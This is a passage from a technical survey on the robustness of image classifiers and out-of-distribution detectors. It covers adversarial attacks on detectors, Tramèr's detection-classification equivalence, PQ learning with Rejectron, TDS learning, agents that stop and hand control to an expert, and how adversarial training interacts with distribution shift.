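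SaGD's results are also suspicious because its AUROC on CIFAR-100 was higher under attack than without one. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so the strongest attack can never raise a detector's AUROC. This attack must have missed the changes that would hurt the detector most. It came from a public toolbox of attacks on classifiers, and changes that fool a classifier don't necessarily alter the distances that SaGD measures.

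Results for ODIN suggest how large the difference can be. Li, Chang and Chen report an AUROC of 0.552 for ODIN under PGD on CIFAR-10. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.056 when the attack targets ODIN's score directly, on the same kind of network and with the same budget. The second test used more attack steps and partly different OOD datasets, but these differences are unlikely to explain most of the gap. The figures for SaGD, ATD and ATOM should therefore be read as generous upper bounds on their robustness.

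### Defences without retraining

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation, and a developer who uses someone else's network may be unable to do it. *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) introduces PRO, a detector that works on an already trained network. PRO searches for small changes to each input that lower its score, which measures how familiar the input seems. Small changes tend to affect the score more for new inputs than for familiar ones, so a new image that seemed familiar should lose more of its score than a truly familiar one.

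PRO's search gives some protection against an attacker who lowers the scores of familiar images but much less against one who raises the scores of new images. Stoica and colleagues wanted a defence that works in both directions. Their method, ROSS, adds random noise to an image 25 times, computes an ordinary detection score for each copy, and takes the median, $m$. It also measures how unstable the scores are by taking the median of their distances from $m$, which gives a value $s$. The final score is

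$$S(x) = \min(m, t) + \max(0, m - t)\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{s}\right),$$

where $t$ is a threshold that 95% of familiar images exceed. Take $t = 0.6$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, and two images that both have a median of 0.8. If $s$ is 0.02, the final score is 1.3, but if $s$ is 0.1, it is only 0.9. Images with a median below $t$ get no bonus for stability, because some very unfamiliar images have scores that are low and stable.

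The table shows average AUROCs on CIFAR-10 for fDBD, a score that estimates how far an image lies from the borders between classes. "Down" means the attacker lowered the scores of familiar images, and "up" means the attacker raised the scores of new images.

| Budget | fDBD, down | fDBD, up | With PRO, down | With PRO, up | With ROSS, down | With ROSS, up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.762 | 0.695 | 0.827 | 0.749 | 0.810 | 0.810 |
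| 4/255 | 0.589 | 0.435 | 0.724 | 0.476 | 0.743 | 0.746 |
| 8/255 | 0.355 | 0.179 | 0.541 | 0.196 | 0.591 | 0.588 |

ROSS is a clear improvement and works almost equally well against attacks in both directions, but at a budget of 8/255 it does only slightly better than guessing. On CIFAR-100 it does worse than guessing at that budget, with AUROCs of 0.426 and 0.447. More noise would not solve the problem. With a different underlying score, raising the standard deviation of the noise from 0.025 to 0.25 increased the AUROC against the strongest upward attack from 0.189 to 0.505, but lowered it on unaltered images from 0.912 to 0.588, so the detector was hardly useful even without an attack.

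In these tests, the attacker targeted the underlying score and ignored how ROSS combines the noisy copies. Stoica and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack on the complete method, with a budget of 4/255 and five noisy copies. It was weaker than the simpler attack and left the AUROC about three points higher. They attribute this to random noise in the gradients and see no sign that ROSS hides useful gradients from the attacker. But Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack on the randomised detector also failed, until they changed the function it optimised. An attacker who knows more can always fall back on the simpler attack, so the weaker result shows that this adaptive attack was poor and is little evidence of how ROSS would perform against the best one.

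An adaptive attack did find more weaknesses in a defence for factory inspection, where a detector learns from a few pictures of defect-free products and has to flag defective ones. The attack in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) computes gradients through the whole defence, averaging over its random choices and replacing a step that has no useful gradient with a smooth approximation. With a budget of 8/255, it lowered the AUROC by 5 to 10 points more than ordinary PGD in most tests, although it was slightly weaker than PGD on one of the three datasets. Under the adaptive attack, the detector's AUROC ranged from 0.554 to 0.671 across the datasets.

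## What does permission to reject guarantee?

Carlini and Wagner defeated all ten of the detectors they attacked, and most later detectors have also lost much of their accuracy under attacks aimed at them. Better designs might change that, but part of the difficulty is inherent in the task. In theory, the benefit of being allowed to reject depends on which inputs an attacker may submit. A system that may reject can do little better than one that must always answer if the attacker can only make small changes to familiar inputs. If the attacker can submit any input, a guarantee is possible only for a system that may reject.

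### Small changes to familiar inputs

Tramèr (2022) proved the negative result in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. A detector here is a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust on a photograph at distance $\varepsilon$ if it labels the unaltered photograph correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every altered version within $\varepsilon$. Rejecting the unaltered photograph counts as a failure, so a detector can't succeed by rejecting everything.

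From any such detector, one can build a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance $\varepsilon/2$ on at least as many photographs. The classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on the input. If it accepts, return its label.
2. If it rejects, search all the images within $\varepsilon/2$ of the input for one that the detector accepts, and return the label of that image.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

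Suppose the detector is robust at 8/255 on a photograph of a cat, and an attacker changes the photograph by up to 4/255. If the detector accepts the altered image, it must label it "cat". If it rejects the altered image, the classifier searches within 4/255 of that image for one the detector accepts. The search always succeeds, because the original photograph is in that range and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is within 4/255 of the altered image, so it is within 8/255 of the original, where the detector labels every image it accepts "cat". The classifier therefore outputs "cat" in both cases.

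Checking every nearby image is infeasible. Each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to nine whole-number settings within 4 of its current one, which gives up to about $10^{2931}$ images. A gradient method might find an accepted image much sooner, but it could miss one that exists.

Tramèr compares the argument to error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender repeats every bit three times, so that 000 and 111 are the only valid messages. Turning one into the other takes three flips, so a receiver can detect one or two flipped bits. If only one bit has flipped, the receiver can also correct the message by choosing the nearest valid one. In general, a code that detects a certain number of errors can correct half as many. Unaltered photographs correspond to valid messages, and the classifier's search corresponds to the correction.

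The converse also holds for the usual norms. A classifier robust at $\varepsilon/2$ yields a slow detector robust at $\varepsilon$. The detector accepts an input only if the classifier gives the same label to everything within $\varepsilon/2$ of it. Suppose an attacker moves a cat photograph by up to $\varepsilon$ and the detector accepts the result as a dog. The image halfway between the two is within $\varepsilon/2$ of both. The classifier must label it "dog", because the detector accepted the altered image, and "cat", because the classifier is robust around the original. It can't do both, so the detector can't accept the altered image as a dog. The detector also rejects every unaltered photograph for which the classifier's label changes within $\varepsilon/2$, so its accuracy on unaltered images falls to the classifier's robust accuracy.

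Tramèr states the converse for any measure of distance, but the proof relies on that midpoint, and the three-bit code shows that the converse can fail without one. A majority vote withstands any change of size 1.5, since a change of that size can flip only one bit. The converse then implies that some detector withstands changes of size 3, but three flips turn 000 into 111, which every detector has to accept.

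### What published detectors implied

Tramèr uses the theorem to check whether published results are plausible. Ignoring running time, a detector robust on 90% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255 implies a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. Experts would have doubted a paper reporting such a classifier in 2022, when the best classifier trained without extra data reached about 79%. A paper reporting the detector would sound more believable, because many researchers consider detection easier than classification.

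Tramèr made this comparison for 14 published detectors, and the results for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed. Results for the Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues amounted to at least 81% at 20/255, which implies a classifier with 81% robust accuracy at 10/255, where the best known had 59%. The gap has since narrowed but not closed, because the leading model on RobustBench scores 73.71% at 8/255 and cannot score higher at 10/255. Another detector's 75% at a Euclidean budget of 2.9 implied a classifier with 75% at 1.45, where the best had 30%. A detector for MNIST supposedly withstood changes larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could usually have swapped one real digit for another.

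Many inventors had tested these detectors only against fixed attacks. Tramèr treats their results as estimates of the worst case, though some inventors may not have meant to claim that much.

Tramèr doubts that unlimited computing time would make a classifier much more robust than today's, though the results these detectors imply would be less surprising if it did. His reason is that the lack of robustness seems to come more from limited data than from limited computation. Adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, so the remaining problem is generalising to new ones, and the constructed classifier uses no more training data than the detector. It also uses its extra computation only when answering, not in training. This is a reason to be suspicious of the detectors but, as Tramèr acknowledges, it doesn't prove that they fail.

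Results for certified defences, whose robust accuracy is proven, fit the theorem closely. The best certified classifier in Tramèr's comparison had 39% robust accuracy at 4/255, which implies a slow detector with 39% at 8/255. The best certified detector that was fast enough to use had 37% at 8/255. With both budgets doubled, the figures were 33% for the classifier and 32% for the detector.

Despite these results, a fast detector can still be useful if the equivalent classifier would take impossibly long to run. Tramèr leaves open whether an efficient conversion exists, though he thinks this method is unlikely to provide one. The theorem also does not cover stickers and other patches, because its proof depends on the triangle inequality, which the usual measure of a patch's size does not satisfy. It does not apply to new classes either. If an aeroplane is not within $\varepsilon$ of any photograph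 of a cat or dog, the definition of robustness does not constrain how the detector treats it, and the search has no correct label to recover.

### Inputs that can be anything

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) allows the test inputs to be anything. Without rejection, no classifier can then guarantee a low error rate. The training data may not determine the right answer for a distant input, and even close to the training data, an attacker needs to find only one mistake and repeat it. If a spammer finds one image that a 99% accurate content filter misclassifies and sends it 10,000 times, the filter's error rate on those inputs is 100%.

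An ordinary selective classifier doesn't solve this problem. It settles which inputs to reject before it sees the test inputs, so if it accepts the spammer's image once, it will accept it all 10,000 times. Goldwasser and colleagues tested this with handwritten letters. They found one misclassified example of each of eight letters and made 3,000 copies of each example, changing a single pixel slightly in each copy. The copies made up half of the test set. SelectiveNet, a network trained to abstain, had an error rate of 0.02% on ordinary letters. Its reported error rate on the test set with the copies was 76.78%, presumably for the copies alone, since the other half of the set was ordinary.

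A system that sees all the unlabelled test inputs together can detect the repetition. Goldwasser and colleagues trained a classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs and rejected those that were clearly from the test set. With a suitable threshold, this method made few errors on the test set and rejected few ordinary letters. However, thousands of nearly identical copies are easy to detect, and this simple method has no guarantee.

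The guarantee they aim for is called PQ learning, after the training distribution $P$ and the test distribution $Q$. A learner receives $n$ labelled inputs from $P$ and $n$ unlabelled inputs from $Q$. It outputs a classifier $h$ and a set $S$ of inputs that it is willing to classify. If $f$ is the true labelling rule, then with high probability the learner must achieve

$$\Pr_{x\sim P}\left[x \notin S\right] + \Pr_{x\sim Q}\left[x \in S \text{ and } h(x) \ne f(x)\right] \le \gamma$$

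for a chosen tolerance $\gamma$, whatever $P$ and $Q$ are. In other words, it must rarely reject inputs like those in training and rarely give a wrong answer on the test distribution. The definition sets no limit on how often it rejects inputs from $Q$, because if they are all unfamiliar, it may be right to reject every one.

Unlike an OOD detector, a PQ learner may accept a new kind of input as long as it labels that input correctly. It also has unlabelled test inputs, which the algorithms in the impossibility results for OOD detection lacked.

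### Why the learner needs test inputs

Suppose inputs are single numbers, and the true rule labels them positive inside some interval and negative outside it. If the positive training examples run from 2 to 5 and the nearest negative ones are at 1 and 7, the interval must start between 1 and 2 and end between 5 and 7. A learner that rejects inputs in those two ranges never makes an error. It also rarely rejects inputs from $P$, since no training examples fell there.

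The problem is harder if every training example is negative, because the interval could then lie in any gap between neighbouring examples. With 10,000 examples there are about 10,000 gaps, and nearly every fresh input from $P$ falls into one of them, so the learner can't reject every input that falls in a gap.

The learner needs unlabelled test inputs to know which gaps to reject. Suppose there are 10,000 of them, and the learner rejects only the gaps that contain more than 100, answering "negative" everywhere else. The positive interval fits inside one gap, so the learner makes at most 100 errors, or 1%. Fewer than 100 gaps can contain more than 100 test inputs each. A hundred typical gaps hold about 1% of $P$, so the learner rejects few inputs from $P$. Even if an attacker crowds the test inputs into the largest gaps, the hundred largest hold only about 5.6% of $P$.

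### Rejectron

Goldwasser and colleagues generalise this idea to any family of classifiers with finite VC dimension $d$, assuming that the true rule belongs to the family. Their algorithm, Rejectron, has the following steps:

1. Train a classifier $h$ that fits all the labelled examples, and start by accepting every input.
2. Find the classifier $c$ in the family that agrees with $h$ on every training example and disagrees with it on as many of the accepted test inputs as possible.
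3. If they disagree on more than a share $\gamma$ of the test set, reject every input on which they disagree, and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise, stop and use $h$ on the inputs that remain.

Rejectron finds $c$ by running an ordinary training procedure on an artificial dataset. The dataset contains each training example $n+1$ times, with the label that $h$ gives it, and each accepted test input once, with the opposite of the label that $h$ gives it. The repetition makes a mistake on one training example count for more than mistakes on all the test inputs together.

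Rejectron can't stop while $h$ is wrong on more than a share $\gamma$ of the test set. The true rule fits the training data too, so it is one of the candidates for $c$, and it disagrees with $h$ wherever $h$ is wrong. Rejectron doesn't have to identify the true rule, because it rejects inputs until no remaining candidate disagrees with $h$ by much.

There are at most $1/\gamma$ rounds, because each one removes more than a share $\gamma$ of the test inputs. Rejectron never rejects a training example, which means that it is also unlikely to reject many fresh inputs from $P$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the share it rejects is at most about $d/(n\gamma)$. A smaller $\gamma$ therefore means fewer errors but more rejections. The two limits are equal when

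$$\gamma = \sqrt{d/n}.$$

For intervals, $d$ is 2. With 10,000 examples, $\sqrt{d/n}$ is 1.4%. The corresponding rate for ordinary learning, where training and test inputs come from the same distribution, is $d/n$, or 0.02%. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no PQ learner can improve on the $\sqrt{d/n}$ rate for every family.

The full guarantee is weaker than these rates suggest because of its constants and logarithms. With 95% confidence, it ensures only that Rejectron rejects at most 13% of inputs from $P$ and makes errors on at most 26% of inputs from $Q$. Lowering these limits to 1% and 2% would take about 2.5 million examples. The theorem gives no useful limit for a deep network, since the VC dimension typically grows at least as fast as the number of weights. With a million weights and CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, $\sqrt{d/n}$ is over 4, which is above the maximum possible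 error rate of 1.

Rejectron's guarantee also holds against an attacker who knows the training data, the classifier and the algorithm, and then replaces any of the test inputs, including with slightly altered copies. This is consistent with Tramèr's theorem, which concerns detectors that apply a fixed rule to each input. Rejectron computes its rule after receiving the whole attacked batch, and it is allowed to reject all the altered inputs.

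### How many test inputs the system rejects

Although PQ learning sets no limit on rejections from $Q$, one follows from the limit for $P$:

$$\Pr_{x\sim Q}\left[x \notin S\right] \le \Pr_{x\sim P}\left[x \notin S\right] + d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q).$$

The last term is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities of any one event under $P$ and $Q$. Rejection is one such event, so its probability can't differ by more than this distance. If 90% of test inputs come from $P$ and 10% are new, the distance is at most 0.10. A learner that rejects 1.4% of inputs from $P$ then rejects at most 11.4% of the test inputs.

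If $P$ and $Q$ don't overlap, the distance is 1 and the bound is useless. For instance, a PQ learner could reject every image from the hospital with its own stains and scanner, as an OOD detector might, and still meet its guarantee.

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, avoid the square root by returning to Chow's fixed penalty $c$ for each rejection. Their algorithm's expected cost per test input is at most

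$$c \, d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q) + \frac{2d \log_2(3n)}{n}.$$

With $c = 0.1$, a distance of 0.10, and the same $d$ and $n$ as before, this is 1% plus 0.6%. For every classifier that fits the training data, the algorithm calculates the loss if that classifier were the true rule. It then chooses its rejections to minimize the highest of these losses. The calculation uses only the labelled training examples and the unlabelled test inputs, and does not require knowledge of $P$ or $Q$.

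The improvement is possible because the algorithm no longer has to limit rejections of inputs from $P$ separately. This matters when the penalty for each rejection is small. If it is 0.01, an overall penalty of 0.6% could mean that the system rejects about 60% of its inputs, and the bound allows this even if the test inputs come from $P$. A developer who needs the system to answer most ordinary inputs may therefore prefer the PQ guarantee despite its slower rate.

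### What the guarantees assume

Both results require the true labelling rule to stay the same between training and use. Goldwasser and colleagues mention a lung-scan classifier trained before COVID-19. The scans changed, but "abnormal" remained the right answer for a diseased lung, so the assumption holds. The assumption would fail for a content filter if the law changed which content is illegal.

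The theory also requires a right answer for every input. If the question is whether a picture shows a cat, the answer for an aeroplane is "no", and the theory applies even if every non-cat in training was a dog. If the system has to choose between "cat" and "dog", the theory doesn't apply to an aeroplane unless the labels also include "neither".

Another assumption is that some classifier in the family is perfect. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the best one instead errs on a share $\eta$ of inputs from each distribution, then in general no learner can keep both its errors on the test distribution and its rejections on the training distribution below $\sqrt{\eta/8}$. For $\eta$ = 2%, that limit is 5%.

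The learner must also have a batch of test inputs before it decides what to reject. An email filter could process a batch overnight, but a self-driving car can't wait for 10,000 images of the road before it reacts to one. Goldwasser and colleagues reply that late rejections can still be useful. A platform could review the day's images and remove some, and a hospital would benefit from learning that a cluster of last month's scans looked strange.

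Finally, a model may reject some groups of people more often than others. Goldwasser and colleagues cite commercial systems that classified gender from photographs of faces and were highly inaccurate for people with dark skin, probably because most of the training faces were light-skinned. A PQ learner trained on such data might reject those people instead of misclassifying them, and rejection can also be harmful. They say developers should not use PQ learning in such cases, and should instead collect more diverse data or consider not using machine learning at all. Kalai and Kanade also warn that the ability to abstain is no excuse for unrepresentative data.

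### Refusing a whole test set

Rejectron needs a procedure that finds the best classifier in a family for any set of labels, and for many simple families no fast procedure is known. In 2024, Adam Klivans and colleagues proposed an easier goal called testable learning with distribution shift (TDS learning). A TDS learner either rejects the entire test set or accepts it and returns a classifier with a low error rate on it. When the training and test distributions are the same, it must accept.

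Any PQ learner can be turned into a TDS learner that rejects the whole test set if the PQ learner would reject many of its inputs, and otherwise classifies every input. When it does classify, its only possible errors are on the few inputs the PQ learner would have rejected and the few it would have misclassified.

The early TDS learners were fast but far too sensitive. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) points out that these learners could reject a test set because of a shift much smaller than the error rate they were supposed to tolerate. They compare averages of powers and products of the features, which a single extreme value can change a lot. For example, the fourth power of a standard normal feature averages 3, but if one of 10,000 test inputs has a value of 20 for that feature, the average rises to about 19.

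Goel and colleagues find and remove such extreme inputs. This gave the first TDS learners that accept a moderate shift and the first reasonably fast PQ learners for several families. For linear classifiers with normally distributed training inputs, earlier PQ algorithms took time exponential in a power of the number of features, while the new method takes polynomial time for any fixed error tolerance. The method works for any test distribution, but only for certain known training distributions.

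*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) extends fast PQ learning to more complex rules. Its filter multiplies polynomials of the features by the trained classifier's output, 0 or 1, before comparing training and test averages. It therefore checks for excess test inputs separately among those the classifier labels positive and those it labels negative. The rules it covers include DNF formulas, which are true if every condition in at least one of several lists is met. For a formula of size $s$ on $m$ yes-or-no features, with all feature combinations equally likely in training, the running time falls from roughly $m^{\sqrt{s}}$ to roughly $m^{\log^2 s}$. This is a large improvement for long formulas, but photographs don't follow any of the simple training distributions in these results.

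Refusing whole test sets is no easier than rejecting individual inputs when nothing is assumed about the training distribution. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows how to turn any TDS learner that works for every training distribution into a PQ learner, with only a polynomial increase in running time.

If the TDS learner accepts the test set, the PQ learner uses the TDS learner's classifier and rejects nothing. If the TDS learner refuses, its refusal shows that it can tell batches of test inputs from batches of training inputs. Suppose it accepts 99% of batches of 100 training inputs but only 49% of batches of 100 test inputs. If the training inputs in a batch are replaced with test inputs one at a time, the acceptance rate drops by 50 points over 100 replacements, so at least one replacement lowers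 it by half a point or more. Placing an unknown input at that position in the batch gives a slightly better than random test of whether the input came from the training or the test distribution.

Klivans and colleagues combine many of these weak tests to divide the possible inputs into regions. In regions where the TDS learner accepts, the PQ learner uses the classifier that the TDS learner returns. The PQ learner rejects inputs in regions where nearly all of them come from the test distribution. In regions where nearly all inputs come from the training distribution, the PQ learner can give any label, because too few test inputs fall there for the errors to matter.

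Earlier work showed that PQ learning without assumptions about the training distribution is computationally hard even for linear classifiers, if certain problems are as hard as widely believed. Because of the equivalence, the same is true of TDS learning. The fast algorithms avoid this difficulty by assuming a particular training distribution, such as a normal one. The conversion needs a learner that works on many training distributions, because it runs the learner separately on parts of the original distribution.

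Klivans and colleagues also avoided the hardness by letting the learner query the labels of inputs it chooses before it receives the test set. For a linear classifier, these queries can locate the boundary precisely. Suppose all inputs have length 1, the true score is $w \cdot x$, and the learner's estimate of $w$ is off by at most 0.1. The estimated score of any input is then also off by at most 0.1. If the learner accepts only inputs whose estimated score is at least 0.2 from zero, every label it gives is correct, and it accepts every input whose true score is at least 0.3 from zero.

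Many training inputs may lie closer to the boundary than that. The algorithm therefore rescales the data so that a reasonable share of them lie further away, handles those, and repeats this on the rest until few training inputs remain. This gives a fast PQ learner for linear classifiers that works with any training and test distributions. Someone must be able to label any input the algorithm queries, which may be difficult for images if the most informative ones don't look like anything recognizable.

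### Agents that stop and hand over

A photo classifier can reject one image and go on to the next, but an agent's actions affect what it meets later. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends PQ learning to agents that imitate an expert. The learner receives recordings of an expert's situations and actions in a training environment, but only of the situations in a test environment. For instance, a developer might have full data from its own cars on dry roads, but only dashcam footage, which doesn't show how the driver steered, from snowy ones. The learner outputs a policy, which chooses actions, and a rule for when to stop. The agent must rarely stop in the training environment, and in the test environment its cost up to the stopping point must be close to the expert's.

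The SeqRejectron algorithm chooses a policy that fits the expert's recorded actions, and a small set of other policies, called validators, that also fit them. The agent continues until a validator disagrees with its next action, then stops. If one validator would turn left where the agent's policy would go straight, the recordings don't determine what the expert would do there.

A few validators are enough, and the reason isn't specific to driving. If we draw 100 policies at random from those that fit the recordings and set one aside, the chance that it disagrees with the agent before any of the other 99 do is at most 1 in 100, because each of the 100 is equally likely to be the one set aside. Goel, Pei and Wang use a game-theoretic argument to extend this to every policy that fits the recordings, including the expert's own. The agent therefore usually stops before it departs from what the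 expert would have done.

For policies that always take the same action in the same situation, the error shrinks like $\sqrt{\log|\Pi|/n}$, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies under consideration and $n$ is the number of recorded trips. The length of a trip doesn't appear in the formula, although it can still affect the error through the trip's total cost or the number of policies. Treating every step as a separate PQ problem would multiply the number of recorded trips the bound requires by the square of the number of steps, which is a factor of a million for a trip of 1,000 steps.

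Policies that act partly at random are harder to learn, since two of them can differ slightly at every step without clearly disagreeing. The algorithm adds up these differences and stops when the total gets too large. For learners like this one that choose from a given set of policies, the number of labelled recordings needed grows at least as fast as $1/\gamma^3$ as the error tolerance $\gamma$ shrinks, compared with $1/\gamma^2$ for policies without randomness. Lowering the tolerance from 10% to 1% takes at least 1,000 times as many recordings, compared with 100 times as many for policies without randomness.

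Counting costs only up to the stopping point would let an agent drive onto a frozen lake at no cost and then stop. Goel, Pei and Wang therefore also analyse the case where the expert takes over and finishes the trip. They prove that the cost of the whole trip can be kept close to what it would be if the expert drove all the way, so the agent can rarely hand over a situation from which the expert can't recover.

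Their example is a car trained on dry, sunny roads that pulls over when it meets a blizzard. But their guarantee would require recordings of the expert driving in blizzards before the car sets out, so it doesn't cover a kind of weather that nobody has recorded. The guarantee for handing over also assumes that the expert takes control at the exact step where the agent stops. Remote staff with a backlog of requests, like Waymo's during the San Francisco power cut, could not do that.

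## Does training for one aim help or harm the others?

A self-driving car should read signs through light snow, recognize a stop sign despite a sticker on it, and pull over in a blizzard. Its developers would like one network to do all three, but most training methods serve only one of these aims. Some make the network worse at the others, even when a single system could in principle achieve them together.

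### Adversarial training and natural shift

On paper, adversarial training is also a way to generalize to new domains. It is a case of distributionally robust optimisation, which looks for the weights that do best on the worst distribution in some set $\mathcal{Q}$:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\left[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\right].$$

Suppose $\mathcal{Q}$ contains every distribution made from the training distribution by moving each image by at most $\varepsilon$ and keeping its label. The worst such distribution moves every image to the most damaging point within $\varepsilon$, as the attacker does in adversarial training. A network with a robust accuracy of 60% on photographs must therefore classify at least 60% of images correctly in any domain in $\mathcal{Q}$. Zou and Liu, in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Out-of-distribution Generalization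 Models* (2023), cite a similar result, that good robustness implies good performance in a new domain close enough to the old one.

Natural shifts rarely fall within the range the guarantee covers. A camera that brightens every picture by a tenth of the pixel range changes each value by about 25/255, three times the usual limit of 8/255, so the guarantee does not cover its pictures, let alone drawings.

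In 2018 Riccardo Volpi and colleagues tried to cover larger shifts by measuring distance in the network's features instead of in pixels. For a training image $x_0$ with label $y_0$, their method searches for the image $x$ that maximises

$$\ell(f_\theta(x), y_0) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\left\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x_0) \right\rVert_2^2,$$

where $\phi$ gives the features and a smaller $\gamma$ lets $x$ stray further. It adds this image to the training set with the label $y_0$, trains again, and repeats the process a few times. Starting from MNIST digits alone, Volpi and colleagues improved accuracy on other collections of digits, including house numbers. Their method needs no data from the new domain, but it can help only if the images it invents resemble that domain in some useful way.

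Adversarial training might also help indirectly, by changing which features a network uses. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues describe evidence for the hypothesis that the internal representations of robust networks are closer to human intuitions. If so, a robust network might recognize a cat more by its outline, which a drawing preserves, and less by the texture of its fur. Hadi Salman and colleagues found in 2020 that adversarially trained ImageNet networks often did better than ordinary ones after further training on labelled images from a new task. But a later study that Zou and Liu cite found that adversarially trained networks did not generalize better without this further training.

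The broadest evidence against a benefit comes from Rohan Taori and colleagues, who in 2020 tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. They compared synthetic changes, such as attacks and added noise, with natural shifts, such as newly collected photographs and video frames. A model that is more accurate on ImageNet usually does better on the natural shifts too, so they first fitted a curve $\beta$ that predicts accuracy under a shift from accuracy on ImageNet. They then measured how far each model lay above this curve, which they called its effective robustness:

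$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f) - \beta\left(\text{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\right).$$

Suppose ordinary models with 76% accuracy on ImageNet average 64% on new photographs, and ordinary models with 64% accuracy on ImageNet average 51% on them. An adversarially trained model with 64% on ImageNet and 52% on the new photographs then has an effective robustness of one point, because it scores one point higher than the average for ordinary models with the same ImageNet accuracy. But a developer who chose it over an ordinary model with 76% on ImageNet would lose 12 points on the new photographs.

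Taori and colleagues found that robustness to synthetic changes carried over little or not at all to natural shifts. Most training techniques gave models no effective robustness to the natural shifts. The main exception was training on larger and more varied datasets, but even that did not close the gap in accuracy between familiar and shifted images.

The effect also depends on the kind of shift. In 2019 Dong Yin and colleagues found that adversarial training made networks more resistant to noise and blur but less resistant to fog and changes in contrast. Noise makes small changes that vary rapidly from pixel to pixel, much like a typical adversarial perturbation, while fog changes large areas of an image together.

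### When adversarial training prefers the wrong feature

Zou and Liu also cite work by Mazda Moayeri and colleagues, who showed in 2022 that adversarial training can make a network rely more on misleading patterns. For example, suppose a cat-dog classifier can use two numbers. One describes the ears and is always 0.05 for cats and $-0.05$ for dogs. The other describes the background and is 0.5 for cats and $-0.5$ for dogs in 90% of the training photographs, with the signs reversed in the remaining 10%.

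A classifier that uses the ears is right every time, but an attacker with a budget of 0.1 can change the ear feature from 0.05 to $-0.05$, which makes it useless. The attacker cannot reverse the sign of the background, so a classifier that uses the background keeps a robust accuracy of 90%. Adversarial training should therefore favour the background. In a new domain where backgrounds have nothing to do with the animal, the ordinary classifier is still always right, while the adversarially trained one is right half the time.

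In this example, no classifier can satisfy both aims because the attack can erase the only reliable feature. For photographs, the aims are usually compatible. Most people can recognise a cat in a photograph altered within the usual budget and in a drawing, so reliable features must survive in both, even if current training often fails to find them. Developers may also make the conflict worse by choosing a budget so large that the attack can destroy fine details the network needs.

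### Does robustness survive a shift?

A network may also be attacked in a new domain. Zou and Liu tested this on five image datasets from DomainBed by attacking images from the domain left out of training. They limited the perturbation to 0.1 for digits and 4/255 for other images. The table gives accuracy on these images under a 20-step PGD attack.

| Training method | Rotated digits | Coloured digits | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome | Average |
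|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0.6% | 5.8% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| CDANN | 0.9% | 8.2% | 3.0% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 2.7% |
| MAT | Not tested | 10.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.8% | – |
| Adversarial training | 93.4% | 51.6% | 42.6% | 48.1% | 30.2% | 53.2% |
| RDANN | 93.5% | 51.1% | 44.9% | 48.1% | 28.6% | 53.3% |

CDANN, a relative of DANN that aligns features across domains, had the best average of the existing methods tested on all five collections, but even its 3.0% on VLCS fell to zero under AutoAttack. The result for MAT is more surprising, because MAT uses a form of adversarial training to improve generalization. The result suggests that training on adversarially chosen changes protects a network only against similar changes.

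Ordinary adversarial training on the source domains did far better. Zou and Liu's method, RDANN, is also designed to make the worst-case loss similar across the source domains, but this added almost nothing on average. All these figures measure accuracy under attack, so they do not show that adversarial training helps with unaltered images from a new domain.

Zou and Liu prove in a simple setting that robustness suffers more when the new domain is further away. Each class is a round cloud of points with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the centres of the two clouds lie at $\mu$ and $-\mu$. Successive domains rotate this picture by an angle $\alpha$. If $\vartheta$ is the angle between a linear classifier's direction and the centre $\mu$ in the test domain, the classifier's error under a Euclidean attack is

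$$\Phi\left(\frac{\varepsilon - \lVert\mu\rVert\cos\vartheta}{\sigma}\right).$$

Suppose three domains lie at 0, 30 and 60 degrees, with $\lVert\mu\rVert = 3$ and $\sigma = \varepsilon = 1$. Training on the outer two gives a classifier at 30 degrees, which matches the unseen middle domain exactly. Its error there is 0.1% without an attack and 2.3% with one. Training on the first two gives a classifier at 15 degrees, 45 degrees away from the unseen third domain, where its error is 1.7% without an attack and 13.1% with one. The shift alone adds about 1.6 percentage points of error and the attack alone about 2.1, but together they add 13 because both reduce the same margin.

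The rotated digits follow this pattern. RDANN's accuracy under attack was 95.3% or 95.6%, depending on the angle, when the unseen rotation was in the middle of the range. It was 90.8% and 89.0% at the two ends.

*OODRobustBench*, a 2024 benchmark by Lin Li and colleagues, tested this on a much larger scale, evaluating 706 robust models under 23 shifts in the data and six kinds of attack that the models had not trained against. Robust accuracy dropped severely under these shifts, but models with higher robust accuracy on familiar images also tended to have it on shifted ones. The relation was close to linear, so progress on the usual leaderboard carries over to shifted data. Li and colleagues predicted from this relation that existing methods are unlikely to reach high robustness under shift.

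### What outlier exposure does to familiar classes

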